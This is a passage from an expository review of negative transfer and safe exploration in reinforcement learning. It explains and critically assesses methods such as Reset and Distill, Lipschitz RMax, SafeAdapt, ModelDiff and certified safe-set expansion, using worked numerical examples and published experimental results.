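Theorems about transfer usually rule this problem out by assumption. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes limits on how much more often a policy visits any state than the data contain it, a condition known as concentrability. If $\kappa$ is that limit in the source task, the bound there has the form

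$$\text{error in estimated values} \le \frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{1-\gamma} \times \text{error in the one-step signal}$$

It imposes a similar condition on the target. If icy roads make up 1 in 100 of the states a policy visits but 1 in 10,000 of the states in the data, $\kappa$ must be at least 100, and at $\kappa = 100$ a bound of this form is ten times looser than at $\kappa = 1$. If the data contain no icy roads, no finite $\kappa$ is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

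### A network that has become hard to retrain

Earlier training can also change a network's weights in ways that make it learn the target task poorly, even if nothing it learned is misleading. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. A network that trains on a series of tasks gradually becomes worse at learning new ones than a freshly initialised network. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this loss, in which the network either fails to fit the new data or fits them but does badly on inputs it has not seen.

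RL is especially prone to the problem because the network's training targets depend on its own changing estimates, so they shift even within a single task. Researchers look for symptoms such as dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input, or a low feature rank, where the network represents different states in nearly the same way.

Loss of plasticity and misleading knowledge need different remedies. Better-matched source data would help an agent that had learned the wrong effects of a drug, but it would not restore a network's ability to learn once that was mostly lost. The developer would have to reset or repair part of the network.

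### Negative transfer and forgetting

Negative transfer is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys the ability to do an old one. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) notes that work on continual learning, the study of learning tasks in sequence, uses "negative transfer" for both. Researchers measure forgetting by comparing an agent's performance on the old task with its own earlier performance. They measure negative transfer by comparing its performance on the new task with that of an agent that never learned the old one. If an agent is moved permanently to a new clinic, forgetting the old clinic does no harm, but negative transfer can still harm patients at the new one.

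Wołczyk and colleagues measured both on a sequence of 20 robot-arm tasks (ten different tasks, each repeated once):

| Method | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Penalise any change to the weights | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Penalise changes to the most important weights | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| Reserve part of the network for each task | 0.00 | 0.19 |

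Plain fine-tuning erased most of what the agent had learned but made new tasks easier to learn. Penalizing changes to the weights nearly eliminated forgetting but made new tasks harder to learn. Forgetting can also reduce useful transfer. In some sequences of three tasks, experience of the first would have helped with the third, but training on the second removed part of that benefit.

### Reset and Distill

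*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether loss of plasticity is enough to explain negative transfer. The experiments used Meta-World, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which Continual World is built, and two standard algorithms. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from a large store of past experience, while PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses only recent experience. Agents trained for 3 million steps on each task.

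Both algorithms learned to push an object past a wall and to close a window when trained from scratch. The researchers then trained agents to sweep an object into a hole, then to push one past the wall, and then to close the window. They let every weight change freely, so nothing forced the network to preserve old skills. Both algorithms still failed completely at the wall task.

The networks showed two symptoms of lost plasticity, many dormant neurons and a low feature rank, but two other indicators were the opposite of what the theory predicts. Ahn and colleagues tried four published remedies, each aimed at a different symptom. One of them, ReDo, resets dormant neurons, and another, InFeR, preserves the feature rank. With all four, the success rate at the wall task stayed well below that of agents trained from scratch.

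Two further results suggest that the content of the earlier task caused the problem. If the network had simply lost its ability to learn, it should have struggled with the third task too, but it did much better at closing the window than at pushing past the wall. The researchers also gave agents a newly initialised network for the wall task but fed it features from the old one. SAC still struggled, and it succeeded only when they removed that connection. A new network has not lost any plasticity, so in this case the old features must have done the damage. The evidence does not rule out loss of plasticity as a factor in other cases, since the known indicators may miss some forms of it.

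To see how common negative transfer is, Ahn and colleagues chose 24 tasks that agents could learn from scratch and ran 780 experiments in which an agent trained on two tasks in a row. Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. With SAC, it rarely occurred when a plate-sliding task came first or second. Pushing tasks did little harm to later ones but were hard to learn after others, while sweeping tasks showed negative transfer in both positions.

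Their remedy gives the agent two networks. One learns each new task and goes back to random weights before the next. The other never acts during training. It learns to imitate the first network on each task while rehearsing stored examples from earlier ones, so that it does not forget. The researchers tested this on sequences of eight tasks and measured the average difference in final success from learning each task from scratch, in percentage points:

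| Method | Easy sequence (SAC / PPO) | Hard sequence (SAC / PPO) | Random sequences (SAC / PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −10 / −38 | −50 / −62 | −19 / −43 |
| Imitation of old policies plus InFeR | −12 / −8 | −50 / −46 | −23 / −29 |
| Reset and Distill | 0 / +3 | −4 / +3 | −1 / +1 |

InFeR helped PPO considerably on the easy sequence, so treating lost plasticity can help, but most of the loss remained on the hard sequence. The random sequences are the best guide to the problem's typical size, because the researchers built the hard sequence from pairs they already knew showed negative transfer.

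Reset and Distill scores close to zero because its learning network starts every task from scratch. This removes negative transfer but also positive transfer, a limitation that Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. That may be acceptable for a robot in a simulator, but a developer who wanted transfer because each real trial is dangerous would still need the full number of trials.

### Evidence for and against the result

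Later work by the same group supports the finding. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2025) report in *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* that methods designed to increase positive transfer do not solve the problem either. Their conference slides mention further results on Atari games.

Continual World is the main evidence against frequent negative transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues trained SAC agents on one of ten tasks, fine-tuned them on another and measured forward transfer for each pair. Transfer was negative for only a few pairs, and the effects were small. Some tasks, such as unplugging a peg, benefited from almost any earlier task. However, the two groups measured different things. Wołczyk and colleagues gave agents 1 million steps per task and averaged success over all of training, which rewards a fast start, while Ahn and colleagues allowed 3 million steps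 and compared success at the end.

The training procedure also affects transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues found that even repeating the same task sometimes helped little, mainly because their agents discarded stored experience and went back to taking random actions at each change of task.

Research on plasticity gives some reason to expect less damage outside these benchmarks. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, found that the loss of plasticity disappeared when they stored past data and processed it with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They tested regression, classification and the evaluation of fixed policies, but not agents that had to learn how to act. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that benchmarks may exaggerate the problem because they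 switch tasks abruptly, while many real conditions change gradually. That argument applies more to a market that drifts over several months than to a car that moves overnight from one city to another.

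## Methods that limit the harm from transfer

Reset and Distill removes useful transfer along with harmful transfer. Other methods are designed to keep the benefit and limit the harm. Several come with proofs, but the proofs concern different kinds of harm and compare the agent with different baselines.

### Upper bounds on untried actions

RMax, an algorithm from 2002, uses an extreme form of optimism in the face of uncertainty. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. RMax gives each action in a state this maximum value until the agent has tried it there a set number of times. After that, it computes the value from the rewards and transitions the agent has seen. The agent always takes the action with the highest value. RMax has a PAC guarantee that limits the number of steps on which it does much worse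 than the best policy.

A ceiling of 10 is wasteful if a similar task has already shown that an action is worth about 4. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, lower the ceiling by measuring how far apart the two tasks are. Their algorithm, Lipschitz RMax, is for a series of tasks that share states and actions but may differ in rewards and transition probabilities. The measurement starts with the difference at a single step:

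$$D(s,a) = |R(s,a) - \bar R(s,a)| + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar V^*(s')\,|p(s' \mid s,a) - \bar p(s' \mid s,a)|$$

The bars mark the source task, and $\bar V^*(s')$ is the best value available there from state $s'$. A change in transition probabilities therefore counts for more when it affects a valuable state. The second step adds the differences the agent could meet later:

$$d(s,a) = D(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} d(s',a')$$

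The distance $\Delta(s,a)$ is the smaller of the two results when the calculation runs in both directions, from source to target and from target to source. Lecarpentier and colleagues prove that the optimal Q-values of the two tasks never differ by more than $\Delta$. The agent can therefore replace the ceiling with

$$U(s,a) = \min\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\; Q^*_{\text{source}}(s,a) + \Delta(s,a)\right)$$

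Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the two tasks have the same transitions, but their rewards differ by 0.3 everywhere. Then $d = 0.3 + 0.9d$, so $\Delta = 3$. An action worth 4 in the source is worth at most 7 in the target, so once the agent has found another action worth 8 in the same state, it never needs to try this one. If the rewards differ by 0.8, $\Delta$ is 8 and the bound becomes $4 + 8 = 12$. This exceeds the ceiling of 10, so the ceiling applies instead, nothing transfers, and the agent explores as ordinary RMax would.

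In the corridor example, transfer did harm because the agent copied a value of 0 for a move that was worth 1 in the target. Adding $\Delta$ prevents that error because it keeps $U$ from falling below the true value, so the agent cannot permanently dismiss the best action. The minimum in the formula keeps $U$ from rising above the RMax ceiling, so the agent never has more to rule out than it would without transfer. The limit on the number of samples for RMax includes a factor for all $SA$ state-action pairs, while the limit for Lipschitz RMax counts only the pairs whose $U$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in that state, or exceeds it.

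This is a comparison of worst cases, so a particular run can still begin badly. Suppose the agent in the corridor knows exactly how the two tasks differ and learns each move after one try. In the lower square, its bound is 2 for moving down and 1.62 for moving up, so on the first run it walks to the bottom, where the reward used to be. It finds nothing there and reaches the reward at the top on the second run. An RMax agent that breaks ties at random might have found the reward on the first run.

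### What the upper bound depends on

An agent starting a new task cannot calculate $\Delta$ because it does not yet know the task's rewards and transitions. It has to assume the largest possible difference for state-action pairs it has not explored. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the one-step difference can be as large as 19, which makes the bound useless at the start. Lecarpentier and colleagues therefore let the designer state a limit on the one-step difference. With a limit of 0.1, $\Delta$ is 1 before the agent has taken a step.

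If the designer's limit is wrong, the guarantee fails. In the two-clinic example, each patient is a single decision, so $\Delta$ is the difference in success rates. The source clinic's rates were 80% for the high dose and 60% for the low one. If the designer assumes that rates differ by at most 10 percentage points between clinics, the agent treats 70% as the highest possible success rate for the low dose. If the high dose still works for 80% of patients at the target clinic but the low dose works for 95%, the agent learns that the high dose beats 70% and never tries the low one. Every later patient then has a chance of success 15 percentage points lower than the low dose would have given. Ordinary RMax would have avoided this by trying both doses.

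The agent can instead estimate the limit from the tasks it has already met, if those tasks are drawn at random from a finite set. Under Lecarpentier and colleagues' formula, the agent needs 17 draws to be 95% confident in its estimate when the set has five equally likely tasks, and more than 360 when the rarest task comes up only 1% of the time.

The agent must also know each task accurately enough. Its estimated transition probabilities may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, so the calculation has to allow for extra distance at every step. Each step of looking ahead can then multiply the distance by up to $\gamma(1+\varepsilon)$, and the total stays finite only if $\gamma(1+\varepsilon)$ is below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.11, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it must be below about 0.01, which takes roughly 120 times as many samples of each state-action pair.

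Lecarpentier and colleagues tested Lipschitz RMax on an 11-by-11 grid with three goal cells in one corner. The tasks differed in the size of the rewards and in how often the agent slipped and made an unintended move. The agent faced 15 tasks in sequence, drawn from a set of five, with 2,000 short episodes in each. It benefited from transfer by the second task, while an earlier method with a similar guarantee did not benefit until the twelfth. Lipschitz RMax never did worse than RMax. However, the agent treated a state-action pair as known after ten visits, far too few to estimate a slipping probability to within the stated accuracy of 0.01. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover these settings, though the result is encouraging evidence about the algorithm.

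The agent's returns on the grid were high at first, while it used what it had transferred, and then fell as it explored unfamiliar regions, most of which turned out to be poor. It settled on the best policy only after that. In a clinic, patients in this exploration phase would receive treatments mainly because nobody could yet rule the treatments out.

Measuring similarity is not enough to prevent harmful transfer without the cautious bound. Lecarpentier and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds the most similar source state for each target state and copies its Q-values. They apply it to a corridor that ends in a junction, with the reward on one side in the source and on the other side in the target. The corridor squares match perfectly, so the agent copies their values and turns the wrong way at the end. The agent takes longer to correct this mistake when the corridor is longer.

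The main practical obstacle is the number of states. The algorithm needs a finite list of them, and its computing time grows with the cube of their number, so doubling the number of states makes the computation take about eight times as long. Lecarpentier and colleagues leave a scalable version to future work.

### Choosing which sources to use

An agent that learns offline has to decide from the records which sources to trust. In *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, Guo (2026) does this by testing whether each source helps predict the target's own records.

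The method starts from a fixed set of records from the target and one from each source. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each Q-value both an estimate and a standard deviation. Because the model covers all the tasks jointly, records from one can sharpen the estimates for another. The agent then ranks actions by a pessimistic score:

$$Q^-(s,a) = \mu(s,a) - \alpha\,\sigma(s,a)$$

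In this formula, $\mu$ is the estimate, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\alpha$ the weight on uncertainty, which Guo set to 0.75 in the simulations. Suppose one treatment has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has an estimated value of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Their scores are 3.5 and 4.2, so the agent picks the second. RMax would instead favour the more uncertain treatment to learn about it. Pessimism makes sense offline, where the agent cannot learn from a bad choice. The agent also ignores actions that are too rare in the target records.

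To select sources, Guo holds back part of the target records and predicts them twice, once from the remaining target records and once with a source added. A source gains weight if it improves the prediction and loses weight if its states and actions are distributed differently from the target's. Every source starts with a weight of 0.35 and is included only if it reaches 0.5. A source that does not change the prediction is therefore excluded, and even one with a perfectly matching distribution must make the held-back records nearly three times as likely as they were without it. Finally, Guo compares the chosen set with the target records alone and uses only the target records if the sources do not improve the prediction.

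The simulations had one target task and five sources. Two sources were close to the target, one was a weak match and two were harmful. The harmful sources greatly overestimated the value of the last of four actions, which made up only 3% of the target records. A target sample of 30 records therefore has about one example of that action on average, which is hardly enough to correct the overestimate. Guo ran 30 simulations at each of five sample sizes and counted harm as material when the average true value of the chosen actions fell more than 0.010 below what the agent achieved without any sources. By comparison, the built-in advantage of the best action over the next was 0.03 before variation between states.

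| Records per task | 30 | 50 | 80 | 120 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with material harm, all sources pooled | 18 | 20 | 21 | 17 | 8 |
| Runs with material harm, selected sources | 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Pooling everything did material harm in more than half the runs at every size but the largest. Selection did much better, although it still failed in about a quarter of the runs with 50 or 80 records. It failed less often at 30 records, probably because it used few sources. The two good sources had average weights of about 0.42 at that size, below the threshold, so the method must often have left them out. With somewhat more data, it would have included sources more often, but still on the basis of little evidence. Zero failures in 30 runs at the largest size is a good result, but by the rule of three it rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

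Guo states that the method has no unconditional guarantee. The theorems show that, under conditions on the data and the model, the weight on sets of sources that predict the target poorly shrinks toward zero as records accumulate. A further condition has to link good prediction to accurate Q-values, since a source could help predict common actions and still mislead the agent about a rare one. For a given finite dataset, the fallback check does not ensure that the agent does at least as well as it would without transfer. The pessimistic score is also not automatically a valid lower bound on an action's value.

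Guo also shows a limit on how far source data can replace target data. In a model where two tasks' Q-values have a correlation of 0.9, perfect knowledge of the source still leaves 19% of the target's original variance ($1 - 0.9^2$), which more source records cannot remove. The agent can count source records as target records only if the tasks share exactly the same underlying function, up to a known scale.

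Guo also tested the method on records of human decisions, using some participants' data as sources for another participant. The selected sources gave a higher average expected immediate payoff than the target participant's data alone or the same number of sources picked at random. Immediate payoff is a narrower measure than the long-term reward that matters in treating a patient.

### Keeping the policy inside a certified set

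A policy that was safe in the source can also become unsafe as it adapts to the target. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by limiting how far each of the network's weights can change.

The developer supplies a policy that is already safe in the source task and a rule that labels dangerous actions there. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state. The method then searches for an allowed range around the current value of each weight, such that every network within these ranges prefers a safe action wherever an unsafe one exists. Because it cannot check the networks one by one, it passes whole ranges of weights through the calculation to obtain guaranteed limits on the outputs. Training in the target task can use any gradient-based algorithm, and the method returns any weight that leaves its range to the nearest limit. For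 example, if a weight of 0.50 may move by 0.10 and an update pushes it to 0.75, the method sets it back to 0.60.

The safety test uses the probabilities that the network gives to each action. If at most $M$ actions are safe in any dangerous state, their total probability must be above $M/(M+1)$. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds. At least one of them then has a probability above one third, while all the unsafe actions share less than one third, so the most probable action must be safe. Some safe networks fail this test, so the box is smaller than it could be.

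The guarantee is unusually strong because it is not probabilistic. At every point in training, the policy would choose only safe actions if returned to the source task. The proof assumes a finite set of states and actions, at least one safe action in every dangerous state, a source policy that passes the test, and an agent that always takes its most probable action.

The certificate does not guarantee safety in the target task. In Frozen Lake, one of the two test environments, the agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes were in different places in the source and target tasks. The certificate covers only the holes in the source task, so the agent can still fall into the new ones while it learns where they are. It would carry over to the target task only if the same actions were dangerous there and the network received the same inputs. The certificate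 also assumes that the agent takes the most probable action, which does not hold during exploration because PPO, the training algorithm, picks actions at random according to their probabilities.

Anisimov and colleagues compared three ways of adapting a Frozen Lake policy, with ten runs of each:

| Method | Safe episodes in the old task | Reward in the old task | Success in the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
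| Unrestricted fine-tuning | 10% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 60% | 0.30 | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |

On this small grid, keeping the agent safe in the old task did not reduce its performance in the new one, but it may in larger tasks. On an 8-by-8 grid, SafeAdapt's performance in the new task dropped modestly, and the theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a good policy for that task. In the second environment, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt matched unrestricted fine-tuning in the new task. But its reward in the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, because the certificate covers only safety, not performance.

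The experiments did not include an agent trained from scratch on the new task, so they do not show whether transfer was positive or negative. A hard limit on the weights could cause negative transfer if the new task needs a very different policy. The method is most useful when the old task still matters, for example when a car will return to its first city.

### From a simplified model to the full machine

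Another way to protect the target is to work out in advance how much safety the policy can lose during transfer. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, do this for machines in which one part of the motion drives another without being affected by it, as a quadrotor's tilt determines where it flies. They train the policy in a simplified model where the aircraft takes on any tilt the policy commands. On the full aircraft, a separate controller produces that tilt with a lag.

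Their theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the full aircraft stays in the safe region for the whole flight:

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the developer accepted in the simplified model. $e_0$ is the initial gap between the requested and actual tilt, and $D$ limits the total change in the requests over the flight. The controller's quality determines $\alpha$, the share of the gap that can remain after each step, and $\beta$, which measures how much a new request widens the gap. $L$ measures how strongly a wrong tilt affects where the aircraft goes next.

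The proof bounds the difference in the probability of a safe flight between the model and the aircraft by adding up the shifts at each step. At each step, the wrong tilt can shift the probabilities of the next position by at most $L$ times the gap. An error that shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ at every step adds up to at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its original size.

Suppose $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $D = 0.4$ and the initial gap is zero. With a good controller ($\alpha = 0.5$), the flight is safe with a probability of at least 93.5%. With a sluggish one ($\alpha = 0.9$), this lower bound falls to 77.5%. Because $D$ counts every change of request, the guarantee weakens on long flights. If the good controller flies 25 times as long with the same amount of manoeuvring per minute, the bound drops below zero and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

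The theorem also assumes that the simplified model is exactly right about everything except the delay in tilting. A wrong figure for the aircraft's mass would violate that assumption, because the same thrust and tilt would then move the aircraft differently from how the model predicts. So the result covers one well-understood difference between model and reality, but not the unknown ones that usually worry developers.

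In simulation, Rabiei and colleagues tested a trained policy with many controller settings and 100 starting positions for each. The aircraft left the safe region only with slow, weakly damped controllers, the same ones that tracked the requested tilt badly. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but they did not compare the failure rates with a calculated value of the limit. Training also used a looser safety target than the proof. The theorem requires the expected total number of unsafe steps in a flight to be at most $\delta$, while the training procedure limited the average per step. Five unsafe steps in a 200-step flight would meet the training limit but greatly exceed the theorem's.

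If its assumptions hold, a bound of this kind could help justify Wendl and colleagues' premise that their fallback policy is already safe in the real task.

### Lower bounds from a known change in reward

If the developer knows exactly how the reward has changed, the source policy can provide a lower bound on the target's Q-values. *ModelDiff*, by Liu, Jeong and colleagues, considers two tasks with the same states, actions and transitions, and known formulas for both rewards. The best target policy must earn at least as much in the target task as the source policy would.

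Calculating the source policy's value in the target task could take a lot of computation when rewards are complicated. Liu and colleagues avoid most of it by calculating only the value of the difference between the target and source rewards under the source policy, then adding that to the policy's known value in the source task. In a task about managing two reservoirs, for example, both rewards depend on the water levels in complex ways, but the difference is just an extra penalty for low water.

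The agent then learns with a DQN (deep Q-network), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and a modified learning target:

$$y = \max\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),\; Q^{\text{source policy}}_{\text{target}}(s,a)\right)$$

Suppose the source policy would earn 6 in the target task after a given action, which sets a floor of 6. If the untrained network's estimate is 1, the agent learns from 6 instead. If the estimate later rises to 8, the floor has no effect. A source policy that performs very badly in the target task sets a very low floor, which the network's estimates soon exceed.

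Liu and colleagues prove that this change never slows value iteration, the procedure that solves the Bellman equation by repeated updates when the model is known. The floor only raises estimates that lie below it, and because it is never above the true value, raising them brings them closer to that value.

The proof does not extend to the DQN, which learns from individual outcomes instead of averages. Suppose an action leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its true value is 5, and the floor is 4. Applying the floor to the average leaves it at 5, but applying it to each outcome turns 0 into 4 and raises the average to 7. A valid floor can thus make the agent overrate an action in tasks with random outcomes.

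The experiments suggest that this problem was not severe in practice. Liu and colleagues tested three tasks (running power plants, managing reservoirs and moving an object) and changed the rewards so that the source policy gave bad advice. In the object task, for example, they swapped the rewards of the two goal locations. Over ten runs of each, their method learned about as well as a plain DQN with no transfer. Two other methods, one that started from the source's value function and one that sometimes followed the source policy, did worse in all three tasks. The first got stuck in the object task. When the source policy gave mostly good advice, Liu and colleagues' method learned faster than all the others.

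Lower and upper bounds on the value of actions would also work well together. With Lipschitz RMax, the agent can skip an action worth at most 7 only after learning that another is worth more. If ModelDiff supplied a lower bound of 7.5 for the other action, the agent could skip the first from the start. But a developer who knows the transitions and rewards exactly can already train in a simulator, so ModelDiff mainly saves computing time. It would reduce dangerous trials only if the known model also described the real road or ward.

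### What counts as no harm

Each of these methods limits harm in some sense, but a developer who needs one kind of protection may get another:

| Method | What it protects | Baseline | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz RMax | Learning speed in the target | Limit on samples for RMax without transfer | True limits on how far the tasks differ |
| Guo's source selection | Policy value in the target | Learning from target records alone | Many records, and good prediction must mean accurate Q-values |
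| SafeAdapt | Safety in the source | Safety rules of the source task | Every dangerous action in the source has a label |
| Bound of Rabiei and colleagues | Safety in the target | Failure rate accepted in the simplified model | The model is wrong only about the controller's delay |
| ModelDiff | Learning speed in the target | Value iteration without the floor | Known transitions and rewards |

A method can provide one of these protections without providing the others. An agent that learns as fast as it would from scratch can still give dangerous doses while it learns, because learning from scratch involves dangerous doses too. A policy with a high average value can still do badly for some patients. And a policy that stays safe by the old task's rules may need more trials in the new task than an agent that starts from scratch.

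The definition of negative transfer compares only learning speed and policy value with those of an agent that learns from scratch. In driving or medicine, such an agent is often unacceptable, so safety has to be judged against a fixed limit on harm. Of the five methods, only the bound for cascade systems sets such a limit in the target task, and it applies to a policy that stops learning before it reaches that task.

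## Exploring without crossing safety limits

Safe exploration methods let the agent keep learning in the real task, but only within a stated limit on harm. How much protection this gives depends partly on how the designer defines the limit.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with two additions: a cost $c$ for each state and action, and a budget $d$. The agent has to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

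$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

The cost might stand for collisions, side effects or money lost. The budget is separate from the reward, so driving faster or earning more cannot make up for exceeding the budget.

This limit applies only to the average cost, so it can permit rare but large losses. Suppose the cost is the energy a car loses in collisions, and the limit is an average of 15 units per run. One policy brushes against soft obstacles and loses 15 units on every run. Another avoids collisions on 99 of every 100 runs but loses 1,500 units on the remaining one. Both policies satisfy the limit because their expected cost is 15 units. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that their guarantee limits the expected cost, not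 the cost of each run.

A designer can choose different costs so that the budget limits rare disasters. If a collision costs 1, everything else costs 0 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the expected number of collisions. A budget of 0.001 then keeps the chance of a collision on any run to at most 1 in 1,000. That still allows about ten collisions in 10,000 runs, and by the rule of three, checking that one fixed policy meets the limit takes about 3,000 runs without a collision. Discounting loosens the limit further, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step 500 adds only 0.007 to the total.

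### Limits at every step

A stricter kind of limit applies to every state the agent visits. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives each state a safety value $g(s)$ and requires it to stay at or above a threshold $h$ at every step of the whole run, including training, with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below the threshold. If the 5% applied to each step separately, the agent would probably fall below it within 14 steps.

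The theorem sets no limit on how much harm the agent can do in the remaining 5% of cases. If a company trained 100 such agents separately, an average of up to five could cross the threshold.

Some limits sound equally strict but allow much more. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) give the example of a portfolio whose value should stay above a critical level. Their formal requirement is that at each moment, the probability of being safe is at least $1-\varepsilon$. Suppose an investor checks the portfolio on 20 dates, and its value is below the critical level on exactly one of them, chosen at random. The portfolio is safe with 95% probability on any given date, so it meets the requirement at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ even though it is certain to fall below the critical level at some point.

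### Growing a certified safe set

One way to respect a limit at every step is to enter only states that the agent can prove safe, and to use measurements there to prove more of them safe. Murali and colleagues illustrate this with a rover on Mars that has to avoid steep ground. It starts in a small area that its designers know to be safe, and it takes noisy measurements of the safety value as it moves. From these it calculates $l(s')$, a lower limit on the true safety value of a certified state $s'$. A new state $s$ can join the certified set if

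$$l(s') - L \times \text{distance}(s, s') \ge h$$

for some certified state $s'$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. Suppose $l(s') = 5$, $L = 2$, the distance is 1 and $h = 2.5$. The safety value of the new state is at least $5 - 2 = 3$, so the rover admits it. If the true $L$ is 3, the value could be as low as 2, which is below the threshold. The certificate is then false, and the rover may drive onto dangerous ground that it has marked as safe.

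An error in $L$ also affects $l(s')$. The rover estimates a state's safety value by averaging measurements from neighbouring states, whose safety values may differ, so the margin of error includes $L$ times the averaging radius. If the designer sets $L$ too low, that margin is too small and $l(s')$ may be too high even before the rover applies the admission rule.

The rover must also be able to reach the new state from the certified set and return through certified states. A crater floor might be flat enough to be safe, but the rover should not enter if it can only leave over a steep slope. Among the certified states that border possibly safe ground, the rover visits the one whose safety value is least certain. Once it has reduced the uncertainty enough throughout the certified set, it stops expanding that set and looks for the highest reward inside it.

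The safety proof works by induction, starting from states assumed to be safe. If every state certified so far is safe and the margins of error are right, the admission rule can add only safe states. The proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, which may be nearly true for a rover choosing between squares on a map but isn't for a car on a wet road.

Murali and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on real Martian terrain, a 40-by-40 grid in which slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. The method never crossed that threshold, while an older method based on Gaussian processes crossed it once. The newer method explored in 0.79 seconds of computing time and reached a mean reward of 0.98, while the older one took 10.73 seconds and reached 0.57. The older method also has a safety proof, but Murali and colleagues chose its confidence setting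 by hand.

They also report 1,979 certified states, compared with 674 for the older method. A 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 squares, so the first figure cannot be a count of distinct squares, and the claim of nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful. The new method is faster to compute but needs more steps, which is the wrong trade-off when each step is risky. The value of $L$ came from an earlier experiment on a randomly generated grid, so the simulated rover's safety depended on a number transferred from another task.

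### Planning against several plausible models

When the agent does not know where its actions lead, it has to learn a model of the dynamics, and many models may fit the same data. Ideally, its policy would keep the expected cost within the safety limit under the worst of them, but finding the worst of infinitely many models is usually intractable. Vignola and colleagues instead draw a finite number of models at random and accept a policy only if its expected cost stays below a slightly stricter limit in every one.

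Suppose the budget is 15, the safety margin is 2, and a policy has expected costs of 9, 11 and 14 under three models. The limit is then 13. The average cost is below that, but the agent rejects the policy because its cost under the third model is above it.

The guarantee requires at least one of the sampled models to be close to the truth. The margin then covers the remaining difference, and it grows with the square of the episode's length, so an episode twice as long needs four times the margin. If each model has a probability $q$ of being close enough, the chance that all $M$ of them miss is $(1-q)^M$. Keeping that chance below $\delta$ takes

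$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-q)}, \qquad q = e^{-k\left(B^2/2 + \phi\right)}$$

The value of $q$ is a worst case. In its formula, $k$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the true dynamics depart from the designer's initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $B = 2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, two state variables require about 66,000 models and four require about 1.5 billion.

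Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their main experiments. By their formula, 30 models are enough for 95% confidence only if each has at least a 9.5% chance of being close to the truth. They call the formula conservative and found that far fewer models kept the agent safe in practice.

A second constraint makes the agent explore. It requires the model's total uncertainty over the states each policy visits to reach a set minimum. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this minimum, the agent does no additional exploration. When no safe policy can meet it, the agent has learned enough and stops.

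Vignola and colleagues prove that the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Some good policies can't be reached this way. For example, keeping well back from a truck and overtaking it briskly may both be safe, but every policy in between leaves the car alongside the truck for too long, so an agent that starts by keeping back may never learn to overtake.

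The main experiments used two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. Over five training runs of each, the agent stayed within its budget in every episode. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks, which is good evidence that checking the sampled models kept the agent within it. However, the experiments used a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover.

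The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind some tyres. The limit was 15 units of energy lost in collisions, so light contact was acceptable. The car started with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy and then learned over 75 episodes, in three separate training runs. It earned more reward than the starting policy, and its average energy loss stayed within the limit. The version that checked only an average estimate lost more energy in collisions.

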